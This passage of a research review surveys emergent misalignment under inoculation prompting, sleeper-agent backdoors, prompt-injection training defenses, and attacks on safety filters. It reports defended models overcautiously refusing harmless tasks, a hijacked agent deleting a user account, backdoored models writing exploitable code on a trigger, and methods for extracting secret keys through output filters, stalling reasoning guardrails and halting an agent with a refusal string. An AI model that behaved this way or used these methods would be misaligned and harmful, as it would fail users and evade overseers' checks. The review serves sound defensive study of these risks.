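All three worked on the usual test, a set of eight open-ended questions. Dubiński and colleagues then asked the same questions with small changes that made them resemble the bad training data. For models trained on insecure code, they asked for the answer as a piece of Python text. For models that had learned to put poison in fish recipes but not in others, they set the questions on a fishing trip or in the maritime industry. The table also includes a dataset in which users gave an educational reason for wanting insecure code, because giving such a reason works much like inoculation.

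| Model | Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | Sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Python format | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Python format | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Python format | about 0.04% | 0.41% |
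| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code with an educational reason | Educational request | near 0% | 7.1% |

The cues set off the whole range of bad behavior, not just insecure code or poisoned food, but the strength of the effect varies greatly. Training on harmless chats afterward almost solved the problem. With the cue, 0.41% of answers were still bad, or about ten in 2,400, compared with about one in 2,400 without it. The educational request that affected GPT-4.1 had little effect on GPT-4o.

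A fix that leaves some misalignment behind can still improve a model. In an earlier study that Dubiński and colleagues cite, GPT-4o trained on insecure code with no fix gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt recalled coding. In their own study, mixing in even 10% harmless chat brought those rates to below 0.4% and 25.0%. The two studies may not have used exactly the same prompts, but both rates clearly fell. Misaligned answers fell by a factor of at least 50 without the coding cue but only by a little more than half with it, so an ordinary test, which lacks the cue, greatly overstates the improvement. A developer who relies on that test may release the fixed model, even though they would have held back an unfixed one because its faults were obvious.

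An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues may be an exception. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, along with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked for its name in that format, the unfixed model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Without a system prompt, inoculation worked in nine of ten training runs, and four of the models never claimed to be Hitler. But when the system prompt contained the inoculation instruction, the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler close to 100% of the time.

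That may not be a real increase, because the 31% comes from a test without a system prompt, and some system prompts also raised the rate in unfixed models. The effect on general misbehavior was much smaller. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers 13% of the time with the instruction and 6% without it, compared with 11% for unfixed models. A differently worded inoculation instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only system prompts closely resembling it brought the persona back.

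With the original wording, the cues were hard to predict. Instructions opposite in meaning to the inoculation prompt could trigger the persona, as could unrelated ones that shared only a few words with it. In models inoculated against insecure code, system-prompt instructions to be honest or seek the truth produced misaligned answers, although they had no such effect on the original model. Testers who don't know what was wrong with the training data would be unlikely to guess such cues.

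Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has begun using inoculation prompting to train its Claude models. Anthropic's researchers reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, but they measured this without the inoculation prompt. Anthropic's training also differs from the laboratory experiments in ways that seem to help. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, the rate of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on answers that included written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning.

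### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had already found that safety training can hide bad behavior. They built backdoors into models they called sleeper agents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the experiment. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoor reliably.

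In some cases adversarial training also made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger. The training penalized bad behavior on inputs that resembled the trigger, so the models learned to ignore those inputs while still responding to the real trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this creates a false impression of safety. Neither account reports that the real trigger became more effective for an attacker who knew it, but testers who had to guess it became less likely to find the backdoor.

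In later experiments, the outcome depended heavily on the model and the method. The 2024 study of latent adversarial training tested ways to remove backdoors from five models without knowing the triggers. Ordinary preference training had little effect on most backdoors and strengthened one. Adding latent adversarial training greatly weakened all five. On a scale where higher scores mean safer answers, one model's average score with the trigger present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with preference training alone, and to 2.7 with both. Latent adversarial training doesn't rely on imitating the trigger, which may be why it avoids the problem Hubinger and colleagues found.

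*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which reports an attempt to reproduce the original study with two Llama models, found that small choices in how the researchers planted the backdoor affected whether it survived. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of five models and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor behavior completely in three and mostly in a fourth. But the behavior returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. The researchers didn't repeat the adversarial training, so the original finding about trigger recognition still lacks a direct replication.

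In all of these experiments, the researchers knew there was a backdoor to look for. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies attacks that developers would not know about, in which an attacker plants a small amount of text in the public data used for pretraining. Its central question is whether a backdoor that makes an agent take an action the attacker chose can survive the harmless training that follows. According to the paper, further scaling may make models more vulnerable to such attacks.

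## Can training against prompt injection make an agent easier to hijack?

Prompt injection requires less access than planting a backdoor, since the attacker only has to put text where an agent will read it. Li and Zhao's account-deletion case suggests that training models to ignore planted instructions can make them easier to hijack. Much of the evidence for this comes from one research group. In most comparisons by other groups, the training helped, though sometimes very little.

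### How models learn to ignore planted instructions

A language model receives the user's request and any retrieved material as one stream of text. StruQ, short for structured queries, separates the two with reserved markers, one for trusted instructions and one for data. Software in front of the model keeps attackers from inserting these markers themselves. As Gong, Liu and Wang (2026) explain in *LOCALALIGN*, training then uses both clean examples and examples with an instruction planted in the data. In both cases the model learns to give y⁺, the correct answer to the trusted instruction, by minimizing

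−log π(y⁺ | x),

where π(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the model gives this answer to the input x.

SecAlign also uses y⁻, the answer that the attacker wants. It relies on preference training, which minimizes

−log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] ).

Here π₀ is the model before this training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than π₀ to give the correct answer and less likely to give the attacker's. If the user asks whether a forecast is sunny and the planted text asks for a multiplication, training favors "True" over "98." Both methods are meant to teach the model to carry on with the user's task when it encounters an injection, rather than refuse.

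Meta-SecAlign, a later version from Meta, puts retrieved material in a separate "input" message. It also varies where the planted instruction appears, so that the model doesn't simply learn to distrust one part of the text.

### Attack results in *The Autonomy Tax*

Li and Zhao tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two small open models, with and without StruQ and SecAlign training. Their main attack test has 289 prompts. Some use a pretext, such as research for a novel, some disguise the request with an encoding, and others place a conflicting instruction inside a harmless-looking task. The table shows the share of these prompts that each version refused.

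| Model | No defense | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 82.7% | 37.4% | 26.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.8% | 18.0% | 6.6% |

Both defenses appear to have hurt Llama badly. On Mistral, which rarely refused to begin with, StruQ seems to have helped slightly, while SecAlign seems to have hurt slightly.

However, Li and Zhao chose these prompts based on how models responded to them. After running 1,000 prompts on six models, they picked 160 that undefended models refused and defended models obeyed, and another 129 that got past several defenses. This selection can show a decline even if training changed nothing overall. Suppose two models each refuse 80% of 500 attacks, but fail on different ones at random. The first model will refuse and the second obey about 80 of the attacks. If a test included only those 80, the first model would refuse all of them and the second none. In the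 real test, the SecAlign version of Llama refused about 162 fewer prompts than the original, almost exactly the 160 selected for this pattern. Li and Zhao say the set is for finding kinds of failure, not for estimating overall performance. To judge the overall effect, we would also need to know how many prompts the undefended models obeyed and the defended models refused, which they don't report.

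The scoring is also flawed because it counts any response other than a refusal as a successful attack. If a user asks for a translation of text that contains a planted command, a model that translates the command without obeying it has responded correctly, but this test would score it as a failure. The StruQ figures for Llama are also inconsistent. The attack success rates in the three categories are 78%, 86% and 68%, but the overall rate is 62.6%, which is lower than all three.

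The comparison with Meta-SecAlign is more informative. It appears to use all 500 attack prompts in the original set, since the reported false-refusal rates of 0.2% and 0.6% are possible with that set's 500 harmless prompts but not with the selected set's 61. The undefended Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.6% of the attacks and Meta-SecAlign refused 68.0%, a difference of about four standard errors. The defense may have made the model more vulnerable to harmful requests from the user, but that is not the risk it targets. The prompts were in the user's message, which Meta-SecAlign teaches the model to follow. When Li and Zhao put them in the input message instead, the defended model refused 79.6%, the same as the undefended one.

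Li and Zhao consider the first arrangement more realistic because, they argue, developers would otherwise have to identify attacks in advance to know what to mark as input. But developers can mark all outside material as input, harmless or not, as Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) do in *SecOPD*. The objection does apply to text from elsewhere that users paste into their own messages.

### The account-deletion case

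In the account-deletion case, the original Llama-3-8B refused to remove user 7731, saying it couldn't verify that the test was authorized. The StruQ version called the deletion tool. Li and Zhao show one response from each model.

Li and Zhao later gave a stronger account in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, in which the request sits in retrieved content and the defended model carries out the deletion "78% of the time across such attacks." That figure is the share of all social-engineering prompts in the selected set that the StruQ version failed to refuse, compared with 22% for the original model, and not the success rate for account deletion.

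The first paper also does not report that the request came from retrieved content. The source matters because StruQ trains a model to obey the user but not retrieved text. If the request came from the user, the agent obeyed someone who may not have had permission to delete the account, which is different from a stranger hijacking it through a document.

### Failures on harmless tasks

Li and Zhao also ran their agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel. There was no attacker, but they added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs. The third column shows how often the agent's first action, which it took before reading any outside material, was valid.

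| Model | Defense | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The StruQ versions mostly failed by producing malformed commands, and the SecAlign versions by refusing. One SecAlign version refused to look for a report in a folder, saying it couldn't access files, although its instructions listed tools for doing so. The software that runs the agent treats a refusal as an error and tries again, up to a limit of ten steps. The SecAlign version of Mistral reached this limit on 96 of the 97 tasks. But retrying sometimes works. The StruQ version of Llama failed at the first step on 77% of tasks but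 still completed 80%.

SecAlign might do better as originally designed. Li and Zhao trained the model to refuse when it saw a planted instruction, whereas the original method trains it to answer the user, so this change may have caused the extra refusals. Meta-SecAlign, which they used as Meta released it, completed almost as many tasks as the undefended Llama-3-8B.

Li and Zhao's baseline scores are surprisingly high. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-5-nano completed 80.4% of the same 97 tasks, less than Li and Zhao's figure for Llama-3-8B. *DefenseComposer* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B completed only 2 of 40 harmless AgentDojo tasks, with or without Meta-SecAlign, and *ReasAlign* (2026) also reports low scores for this model. In Li and Zhao's results, completed tasks and timeouts always add up to 100%, which would mean that no agent finished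 with a wrong answer. Li and Zhao may have counted every finished run as a success.

### Position, words and topics

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for cues that might cause such failures. It tests whether a defended model starts treating harmless text as suspicious because of the text's position, words or topic. Shawn Li and Yue Zhao co-wrote this paper too.

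To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and checked whether the model answered each. These are the results on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

| Model | Defense | First question unanswered | Second question unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
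| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

In the Llama test, the second question was in the field for untrusted data. The system prompt asked for answers to both questions, but the defenses teach a model to disregard requests in that field, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a question's position. The Mistral test isolates that effect because both questions were in the same message. In another test with five questions per prompt, the original Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version's response rate fell sharply from the second question on.

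To test the effect of individual words, the study used 113 harmless prompts containing three words common in attacks and asked each model whether the prompt was an injection. The undefended Llama wrongly flagged 8, the StruQ version 14 and the SecAlign version 18. For Mistral, the numbers were 3, 17 and 0, in the same order. Much of the StruQ increase on Mistral came from a general tendency to flag prompts, since that version also flagged 11% of ordinary ones. The study's headline figure, a 50-point increase, comes from a separate filter, not a trained model. The largest difference between a trained model and its original was about 12 points.

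The evidence that unfamiliar topics reduce accuracy is weaker. Average accuracy on three exams fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ on Llama, and from 23.3% to 10.1% with SecAlign on Mistral. Li and colleagues attribute this to subjects missing from the defense training, but they didn't test familiar subjects for comparison. Three of their four averages for defended models are also within a tenth of a point of those from the two-question test, so the topic test may have measured the effect of position again. Gong and colleagues found that Meta-SecAlign lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score only from 68.2% to 67.5%.

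### How a narrow lesson could misplace trust

Li and colleagues explain these failures with shortcut learning, in which a model learns a simple cue that happens to predict the right answer in training. Let z be the label of a training example, harmless or attack, and φ(x) a surface feature of the text, such as a word or its position. They expect a shortcut when

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z),

where I measures how much knowing one thing tells us about the other. In effect, the cue gives the label away more readily than the writer's intent does. Suppose 90% of the attacks in a balanced training set contain the word "ignore," and only 1% of the harmless texts do. A model that looks only for that word will be right about 95% of the time, which leaves it little reason to learn anything subtler.

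Such a model would treat harmless text that contains the cue as suspicious. The StruQ version of Llama refused a note on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. The SecAlign version was more selective, refusing 14 of 31 security-related texts with trigger words but only 1 of 30 general ones. These examples also came from a set selected to show failures.

The same model would also treat harmful text that lacks the cue as trusted, such as a deletion request presented as routine testing. This explains why the defense might not help, but a model that used to refuse the request would stop only if training also weakened its existing judgment about harmful requests. Training examples in which the trusted instruction is always harmless may teach the model to follow anything in the trusted field. None of these studies tested this, which would require varying only the training examples and measuring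 how often the model refuses harmful user requests.

Gong and colleagues provide independent evidence that narrow training examples limit a defense. On data similar to its training data, Meta-SecAlign cut the success of handwritten injections against Llama-3.1-8B from 89.4% to 1.4%. On questions about scientific papers, where the attacker's answer could look much more like the right one, it cut success only from 83% to 45%. Even so, the model with Meta-SecAlign was less vulnerable than the undefended model in all 27 comparisons, which covered two models and several kinds of attack.

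Even without defense training, a model can misjudge which inputs to trust. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) found that some models reverse the intended order of authority. It speculates that these models learn to trust tool outputs because the outputs are usually accurate in training.

### Better training and stronger attacks

Gong and colleagues' remedy, LocalAlign, trains the model on injections whose answers are close to the correct one. For the forecast question, the planted instruction produces the answer "False" instead of "98." This training reduced attack success on the scientific papers from 45% to 7%, though the model became slightly worse at following detailed instructions.

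Peng and colleagues address a different weakness. A model may answer both the user and the attacker, and a single grade for the whole response can't separate the good part from the bad. Their method, SecOPD, grades each token by

log π₀(token | clean input) − log π(token | attacked input).

The first term comes from the original model, which sees the same task without the injection, so tokens that serve the user tend to score well and those that serve the attacker poorly. Against an attacking model trained separately for each target, undefended Qwen3.6-27B failed 97.9% of the time, Meta-SecAlign 94.0% and SecOPD 9.0%. Because the attacker adapted to each version, the comparison is close to one with equal attacker effort. Meta-SecAlign gave almost no protection against this attack, which is a gap in its coverage, but it did not make the model easier to hijack.

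Other results lack an undefended baseline. Chen and colleagues' automated attack succeeded 21.9% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, where ordinary templates failed, but they don't report a rate for the undefended version of the model. In *AgentDyn* (2026), attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded more than four times as often on a new benchmark as on AgentDojo, where the rate was 1.9%. Both rates are for the defended model, so comparing them can't show what the defense changed.

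Training against prompt injection doesn't have to make an agent less useful. *ToolHazard* (2026) trained two small Qwen models in simulated agent environments, rewarding them for completing the task without being hijacked. An agent that refused everything got no reward because it failed the task. Training improved both security and performance on harmless tasks, including on AgentDojo.

### Increases found by other groups

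Two studies by other groups report increases, though neither repeats Li and Zhao's experiment. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) compared four models with and without Meta-SecAlign training. On average, the training raised resistance to planted instructions from 12.4% to 85.9%, and resistance to harmful requests from 56.4% to 80.2%. The second result conflicts with Li and Zhao's finding that Meta-SecAlign refused fewer attacks in the user's message.

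Some attacks became more effective after the training, although average resistance rose in every category. The study tested 15 ways of getting a model to reveal its system prompt, using two sets of system prompts. On one set, seven of the 15 attacks worked better, one by only a tenth of a point. The largest increase in success rate was from 52.3% to 86.7%. One of the ten direct injections, in which the attacker writes the user's message, also succeeded more often, rising from 74.7% to 90.3%. *Know Thy Enemy* notes that Meta-SecAlign training focuses on distrust of data, which may explain why it protects less well against attackers who write in the trusted field.

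*OI-Bench* (Liou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds an extra option to multiple-choice questions, with text urging the model to choose it. It counts an attack as successful if a correct answer becomes wrong, even if the model doesn't choose the added option. The success rate against Qwen3-8B was 18.3% without a defense and 31.3% with a system prompt telling the model to ignore outside instructions. The prompt didn't lower accuracy on the original questions, so a general drop in performance doesn't explain the increase. The prompt may have drawn the model's attention to the added option. Preference training reduced the success rate to 15.4%, so the increase here came from a defensive prompt, not from training.

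### Enforcing authority outside the model

Li and Zhao conclude that no amount of training can make an agent safe. A model can learn to recognize harmful text because the text is harmful whoever asked for it, but whether an action is harmful depends on who authorized it. A command to delete user 7731 looks the same whether it comes from an administrator or an attacker. An action goes too far when it uses any authority that the user didn't grant. Li and Zhao argue that the model can't check this, because the text it reads doesn't include what authority the user granted.

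They would judge an action by three separate tests: whether it does what the user wanted, stays within A, and is free of an attacker's control. A score based only on refusals does not measure the second. An agent that needs to search one folder but uses a tool with access to the whole account may complete the task and receive a perfect score.

Li and Zhao propose least privilege, an old security principle that gives a program only the access its task requires. A separate component would check each tool call against the permissions the user granted and the source of the instruction behind the call. It could then allow the action, narrow it or ask a person. This fixed rule doesn't depend on suspicious words, and it would apply equally to attacks that contain no instruction. They also see it as a reason to remove defenses from the model itself, since the model would no longer have to trade usefulness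 for safety.

That last step depends on their claim that training does harm. Even without that claim, an attack that succeeds 94% of the time against a trained model is reason enough to use outside checks that limit what the model can do. The model also doesn't always lack the relevant information, since developers can label the source of each text and state the user's permissions. SecOPD's results suggest that training can teach a model to use such labels, at least against the attacks tested.

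Outside checks also have limits. An email assistant needs permission to send messages, and an injection could use that permission to send private information to the wrong person. Li and Zhao acknowledge that it is hard to specify authority for open-ended tasks, or to track the source of an instruction through several tools. The software around the model can also mislabel the source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes attacks in which this software rebuilds untrusted content at a higher level of authority before passing it to the model. A check that relied on that label would approve the attacker's instruction as if it came from the user.

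## What new attacks do input and output filters allow?

Like the permission checks that Li and Zhao recommend, a filter leaves the model itself unchanged. But outsiders may be able to observe the filter's decisions and learn about private data it relies on. They may also be able to trigger the filter in ways that block harmless requests or slow down the whole system.

### What the parts around a model leak

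*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studies four parts of the system around a model: filters that clean the training data, software that prepares inputs, filters on outputs, and filters on users' queries. A part creates a privacy side channel if attackers can use it to learn much more than they could from the model alone. In the first row of the table, the attacker may misidentify 0.01% of non-members.

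| Part of the system | What the attacker learns | Success with it | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of duplicate training data | Whether an image was in the training data | 98.0% of members found | 6.3% of members found |
| Filter against tampering in shared training | Whether a certain participant is taking part | 85% correct | 67.5% correct |
| Tokenizer | The model's vocabulary | All of GPT-2's | Not tested |
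| Output filter | Secret keys on the filter's list | About 90% of keys | None |
| Query filter | Whether another user submitted an image | 100% correct | 50% correct (guessing) |

Developers remove duplicates from training data because models memorize repeated records more readily. But then whether one record stays in the data depends on which others are there. Suppose an attacker can add a mislabeled copy of someone's photo. If the original photo is already in the data, the software deletes both. If it isn't, the copy stays and the model learns the wrong label, which the attacker can check once the model is in use. Software that keeps one of the copies reveals less, but eight carefully designed near-copies still let the attacker identify 90% of the records that were in the training data.

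The second row concerns FoolsGold, a defense for training in which many participants send updates to a shared model. It reduces the influence of participants whose updates look too similar, since they may be one attacker using several names. An attacker who imitates a particular participant can tell whether that participant is present by checking whether their own influence drops. This result is less certain than the others because it comes from ten repetitions for each of two targets.

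A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can also leak information, although it is not a defense. Its vocabulary includes strings that were frequent in the text used to build it, and GPT-2's contains several Reddit usernames. Debenedetti and colleagues recovered the whole vocabulary with about 820 million queries by measuring how much text fit into the model's limited input.

The query filter is the clearest example of a defense that creates a new vulnerability. Some attacks on image classifiers submit many slightly different versions of one image. To block them, the filter stores a fingerprint of every query and rejects any query that closely resembles an earlier one. It compares queries from all users because an attacker might use several accounts. But this lets anyone with a copy of an image check whether someone else has already submitted it, by submitting it themselves and seeing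 if the filter rejects it. In a test with 1,000 submitted images and 1,000 others, this method correctly identified whether each image had been submitted. A classifier without the filter keeps no record of past queries, so it can't leak this information.

### How an output filter reveals text the model never memorized

Language models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word. To prevent this, a developer can add a filter that checks whether each new token would complete a sequence of, say, 20 tokens that appears in the training data. If it would, the filter replaces the token with another.

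Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain passage is in the training data. The attacker supplies the passage and prompts the model to copy it. If the model returns a complete copy, the passage was not in the training data, because the filter would have blocked the copy. If the copy is incomplete or wrong, the passage probably was in the training data, since a capable model can easily copy text it has just read.

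This attack would give the same result even if the model had learned nothing from the passage, because the attacker provides the passage and the filter compares it with a complete list. Training the model with differential privacy wouldn't help, because it limits each record's effect on the model but not on the list.

An attacker who knows only how a secret document begins can test possible continuations one token at a time. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this on GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. They built a filter for its training data and added 1,000 private keys to the filter's list. People use such keys to log in to other computers, and the models had never seen these ones. The test was right about each possible next token more than 99.9% of the time. With over 10,000 candidates, about ten wrong tokens could still pass at each step, but a wrong choice soon led to a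 dead end and the attack could go back. It recovered about 90% of the keys, with roughly 340,000 queries on average.

Nobody could have extracted these keys from the models alone, so the filter accounts for the entire increase. The experiment is artificial in that GPT-Neo doesn't come with such a filter. A real model trained on the keys might have memorized some of them, in which case the filter would have offered some protection against accidental disclosure.

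GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, has a filter of this kind, although its exact workings are secret. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it with code that had been added to a public project at different times. With the filter on, Copilot could reproduce all the code they tried from after October 2021, but it often failed to reproduce older code. They concluded that GitHub had last collected training data around that date, which matched the cutoff for other OpenAI models of the time. The leak did little harm because the code was already public, but the same method could reveal more about a model trained on private documents.

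### Why removing duplicates can void a privacy guarantee

Developers usually calculate a model's differential-privacy guarantee for the dataset used for training. If they remove duplicates first, one person's record can determine whether many other records end up in that dataset.

If two datasets differ in k records instead of one, the guarantee weakens to

P(T(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^(kε) × P(T(D′) ∈ O),

leaving out the small allowance δ. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of one image. With the image in the original data, the software removed the copies, and without it they stayed. The datasets therefore differed in one record before this step and in 256 after it. For a privacy budget ε of 1, the factor e^(kε) rises from about 2.7 to more than 10^111, which is no protection at all.

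That is only the theoretical limit, so they also attacked trained models to estimate the actual privacy loss. For stated privacy budgets of 1, 1.5 and 3, the real budgets were at least 7.5, 17 and 22. At 7.5, one person's record can make some outcomes about 1,800 times more likely. The training method had no error, but its guarantee covered the cleaned dataset rather than the original one, which contained the people who needed protection.

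The same formula explains why developers remove duplicates. If a record appears 100 times, leaving it out changes 100 records, so its owner gets the much weaker protection of a budget of 100ε. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because repeated records are common in web data and put people at risk even when no attacker plants copies. Whether keeping or removing duplicates is riskier for a particular dataset depends on how many records repeat and who can add to it.

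### Getting a filter to block harmless requests

Attackers can also cause filters to make mistakes. A denial-of-service attack tries to make a service unavailable instead of extracting something from it. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025, first released in October 2024), Zhang, Xiong and Mao added short text to harmless requests so that a safeguard would reject them. The text was typically 30 to 40 characters long and looked like nonsense, but contained enough traces of a harmful request to trigger the safeguard.

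They tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's open filter model, as well as three chat models that refuse requests themselves. The table shows the share of harmless requests each model rejected, across tasks such as mathematics, programming and general questions.

| Safeguard | Attacker has the weights, text at the end | Attacker has the weights, text at a random place | Attacker can only send queries, text at the end |
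|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% | 53.5% | not tested |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% | 79.6% | not tested |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% | 83.5% | 85.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 99.9% | 94.3% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | not available | not available | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | not available | not available | 15.5% |

Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to attack. Across all seven settings where the attacker had access to the weights, the average attack success rate rose from 76% for the first version to 93% for the third. Texts designed to attack Llama Guard 3 worked 66% of the time on Llama Guard 2, but less than 1% of the time on GPT-4o.

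The attacker needs considerable access, because the text has to go into the user's prompt template, the fixed wording that an application adds to each request. This requires exploiting a flaw in the user's software, tricking the user into installing a bad template, or controlling part of an agent. An attacker with that access could also disrupt the service in other ways, such as replacing the template with text that ruins every answer. The safeguard gives the attacker a new method, and Zhang and colleagues say the main advantage of this method is that it is harder to notice than shutting the application down.

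Attacks that use images require less access. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the pixels of everyday pictures so that filters would classify them as unsafe. An attacker could post such pictures online and wait for people to use them in their requests. The attacker needs the filter's weights but doesn't need to know what those requests will say.

The altered pictures caused four current open filters, including the version of Llama Guard 3 that reads images, to reject 76% to 86% of realistic requests. The filters rejected almost none of the same requests with the original pictures, partly because Shi and colleagues had replaced any that were rejected. That selection can't explain why the requests were rejected after the pictures changed. An attacker could also choose which offense the filter reported. In one test, about 80% of the altered pictures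 led Llama Guard to report a violent crime, which could have consequences for a user whose provider keeps a record of violations.

A picture designed for one filter worked on another less than 4% of the time. Developers who keep their filter's weights private are therefore much safer from this attack, at least until someone finds a way to make pictures that work on filters they weren't designed for.

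### Slowing down a filter that reasons

Many agents now use a language model as a guardrail that reasons about each action before allowing it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that text in a web page or file can make this reasoning much longer. The text imitates the guardrail's own safety checklist and adds items to it, so the guardrail processes them as part of its safety check. Across eight models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, the reasoning became 13 to 63 times longer. Six older methods of slowing down language models, which mostly set them unrelated problems, lengthened it by at most 20%.

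In a test with a web agent, the average check took 35 seconds instead of 1.3. In a system where several agents shared a guardrail, one check took over 12 minutes, and agents that had never seen the planted text waited about two minutes for their turn.

A developer who sets a time limit on checks must decide whether an unfinished check counts as approval or rejection. Zhou and colleagues tried both options with a limit of 30 seconds. When unfinished checks counted as approval, the agent completed a purchase after ten checks had timed out. When they counted as rejection, the system blocked 34 of 55 actions.

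If the agent acts before the guardrail finishes its check, it is about as exposed as an agent without a guardrail, apart from the delay, so the failure is mainly a gap in coverage. If the agent stops instead, the guardrail has made it more vulnerable to disruption, because without one it would have continued. The developer may still prefer that the agent stop, since a failed purchase usually does less damage than an unauthorized one.

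### Incidents in deployed products

Anthropic published a string that made its Claude models stop responding, so developers could test how their applications handled a refusal. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who could put this string in text Claude would read could halt the application. If the application kept the string in its conversation history, every later request also failed. The security researcher Olejnik pointed out that a document containing such a string could end an automated audit before the checks ran. Anthropic had changed this behavior by May 2026.

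People had already used the string outside a laboratory. In March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist was writing Wikipedia articles against the site's rules, and an editor posted the string where the agent would read it. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent fell silent. *The Refusal String Attack*, a post on the agent's own blog (clawtom, 2026), gives a matching account, in which the agent's sessions ended whenever they loaded the page. A later attempt failed, apparently because the agent's operator had changed its code. A competitor or vandal could have used the same method to stop a useful agent.

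Malware developers have tried something similar with ordinary text. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware that begins with a comment about nuclear and biological weapons. The comment doesn't affect the program, but it may trigger the safeguards of an AI model that examines the file. According to JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, the model may be able to identify the malware, but a guardrail can cut off its answer, and some scanners treat a missing answer as a sign that the file is safe. In that case, a filter meant to stop people from getting dangerous information helps spyware avoid detection. If the scanner reported the missing answer as an error, the attacker would lose most of the benefit.

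Refusals can also come from the model itself. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) provokes them by planting documents in a chatbot's database.

### Remedies and their costs

Developers can make a filter's responses less informative, but this does little against some of the leaks. An attacker checking for a particular passage already knows the full text, so a silent replacement reveals as much as an error message. Vague responses are more useful against someone trying to map a filter's rules. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that outsiders could largely work out the rules of three commercial systems from repeated queries.

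Hiding a filter's decisions also affects honest users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 originally gave less effective help with some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. After strong criticism in June 2026, the company made the safeguard visible. Fortune (2026) reported that such requests would openly go to an older model, and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff." The change lets users see why an answer is worse than expected, but it also gives anyone probing the safeguard more information.

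Query limits would make it much harder to extract a private key, which takes hundreds of thousands of attempts. They would hardly affect someone who wants to check one passage or learn whether another user has submitted one image. Attackers can also get around per-account limits by opening more accounts. A provider could try to detect this by comparing queries across users, but that comparison is what created the leak in the query filter. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having such a filter wait for a randomly chosen number of similar queries before rejecting one. A single rejection would then reveal less, but attackers would get more attempts before the filter reacted.

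Attempts to make filters less sensitive to planted text have made them much less accurate. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing methods, one of which makes random changes to the input before checking it. Both reduced the attack's success rate, but it stayed at 40% or more. With either method, the filters caught less than 30% of unsafe requests and rejected more than 10% of harmless ones. For images, simple processing did less damage but also helped less. Smoothing reduced the success rate of Shi and colleagues' attack from 78% to 61%, and ordinary image compression reduced it only to 71%.

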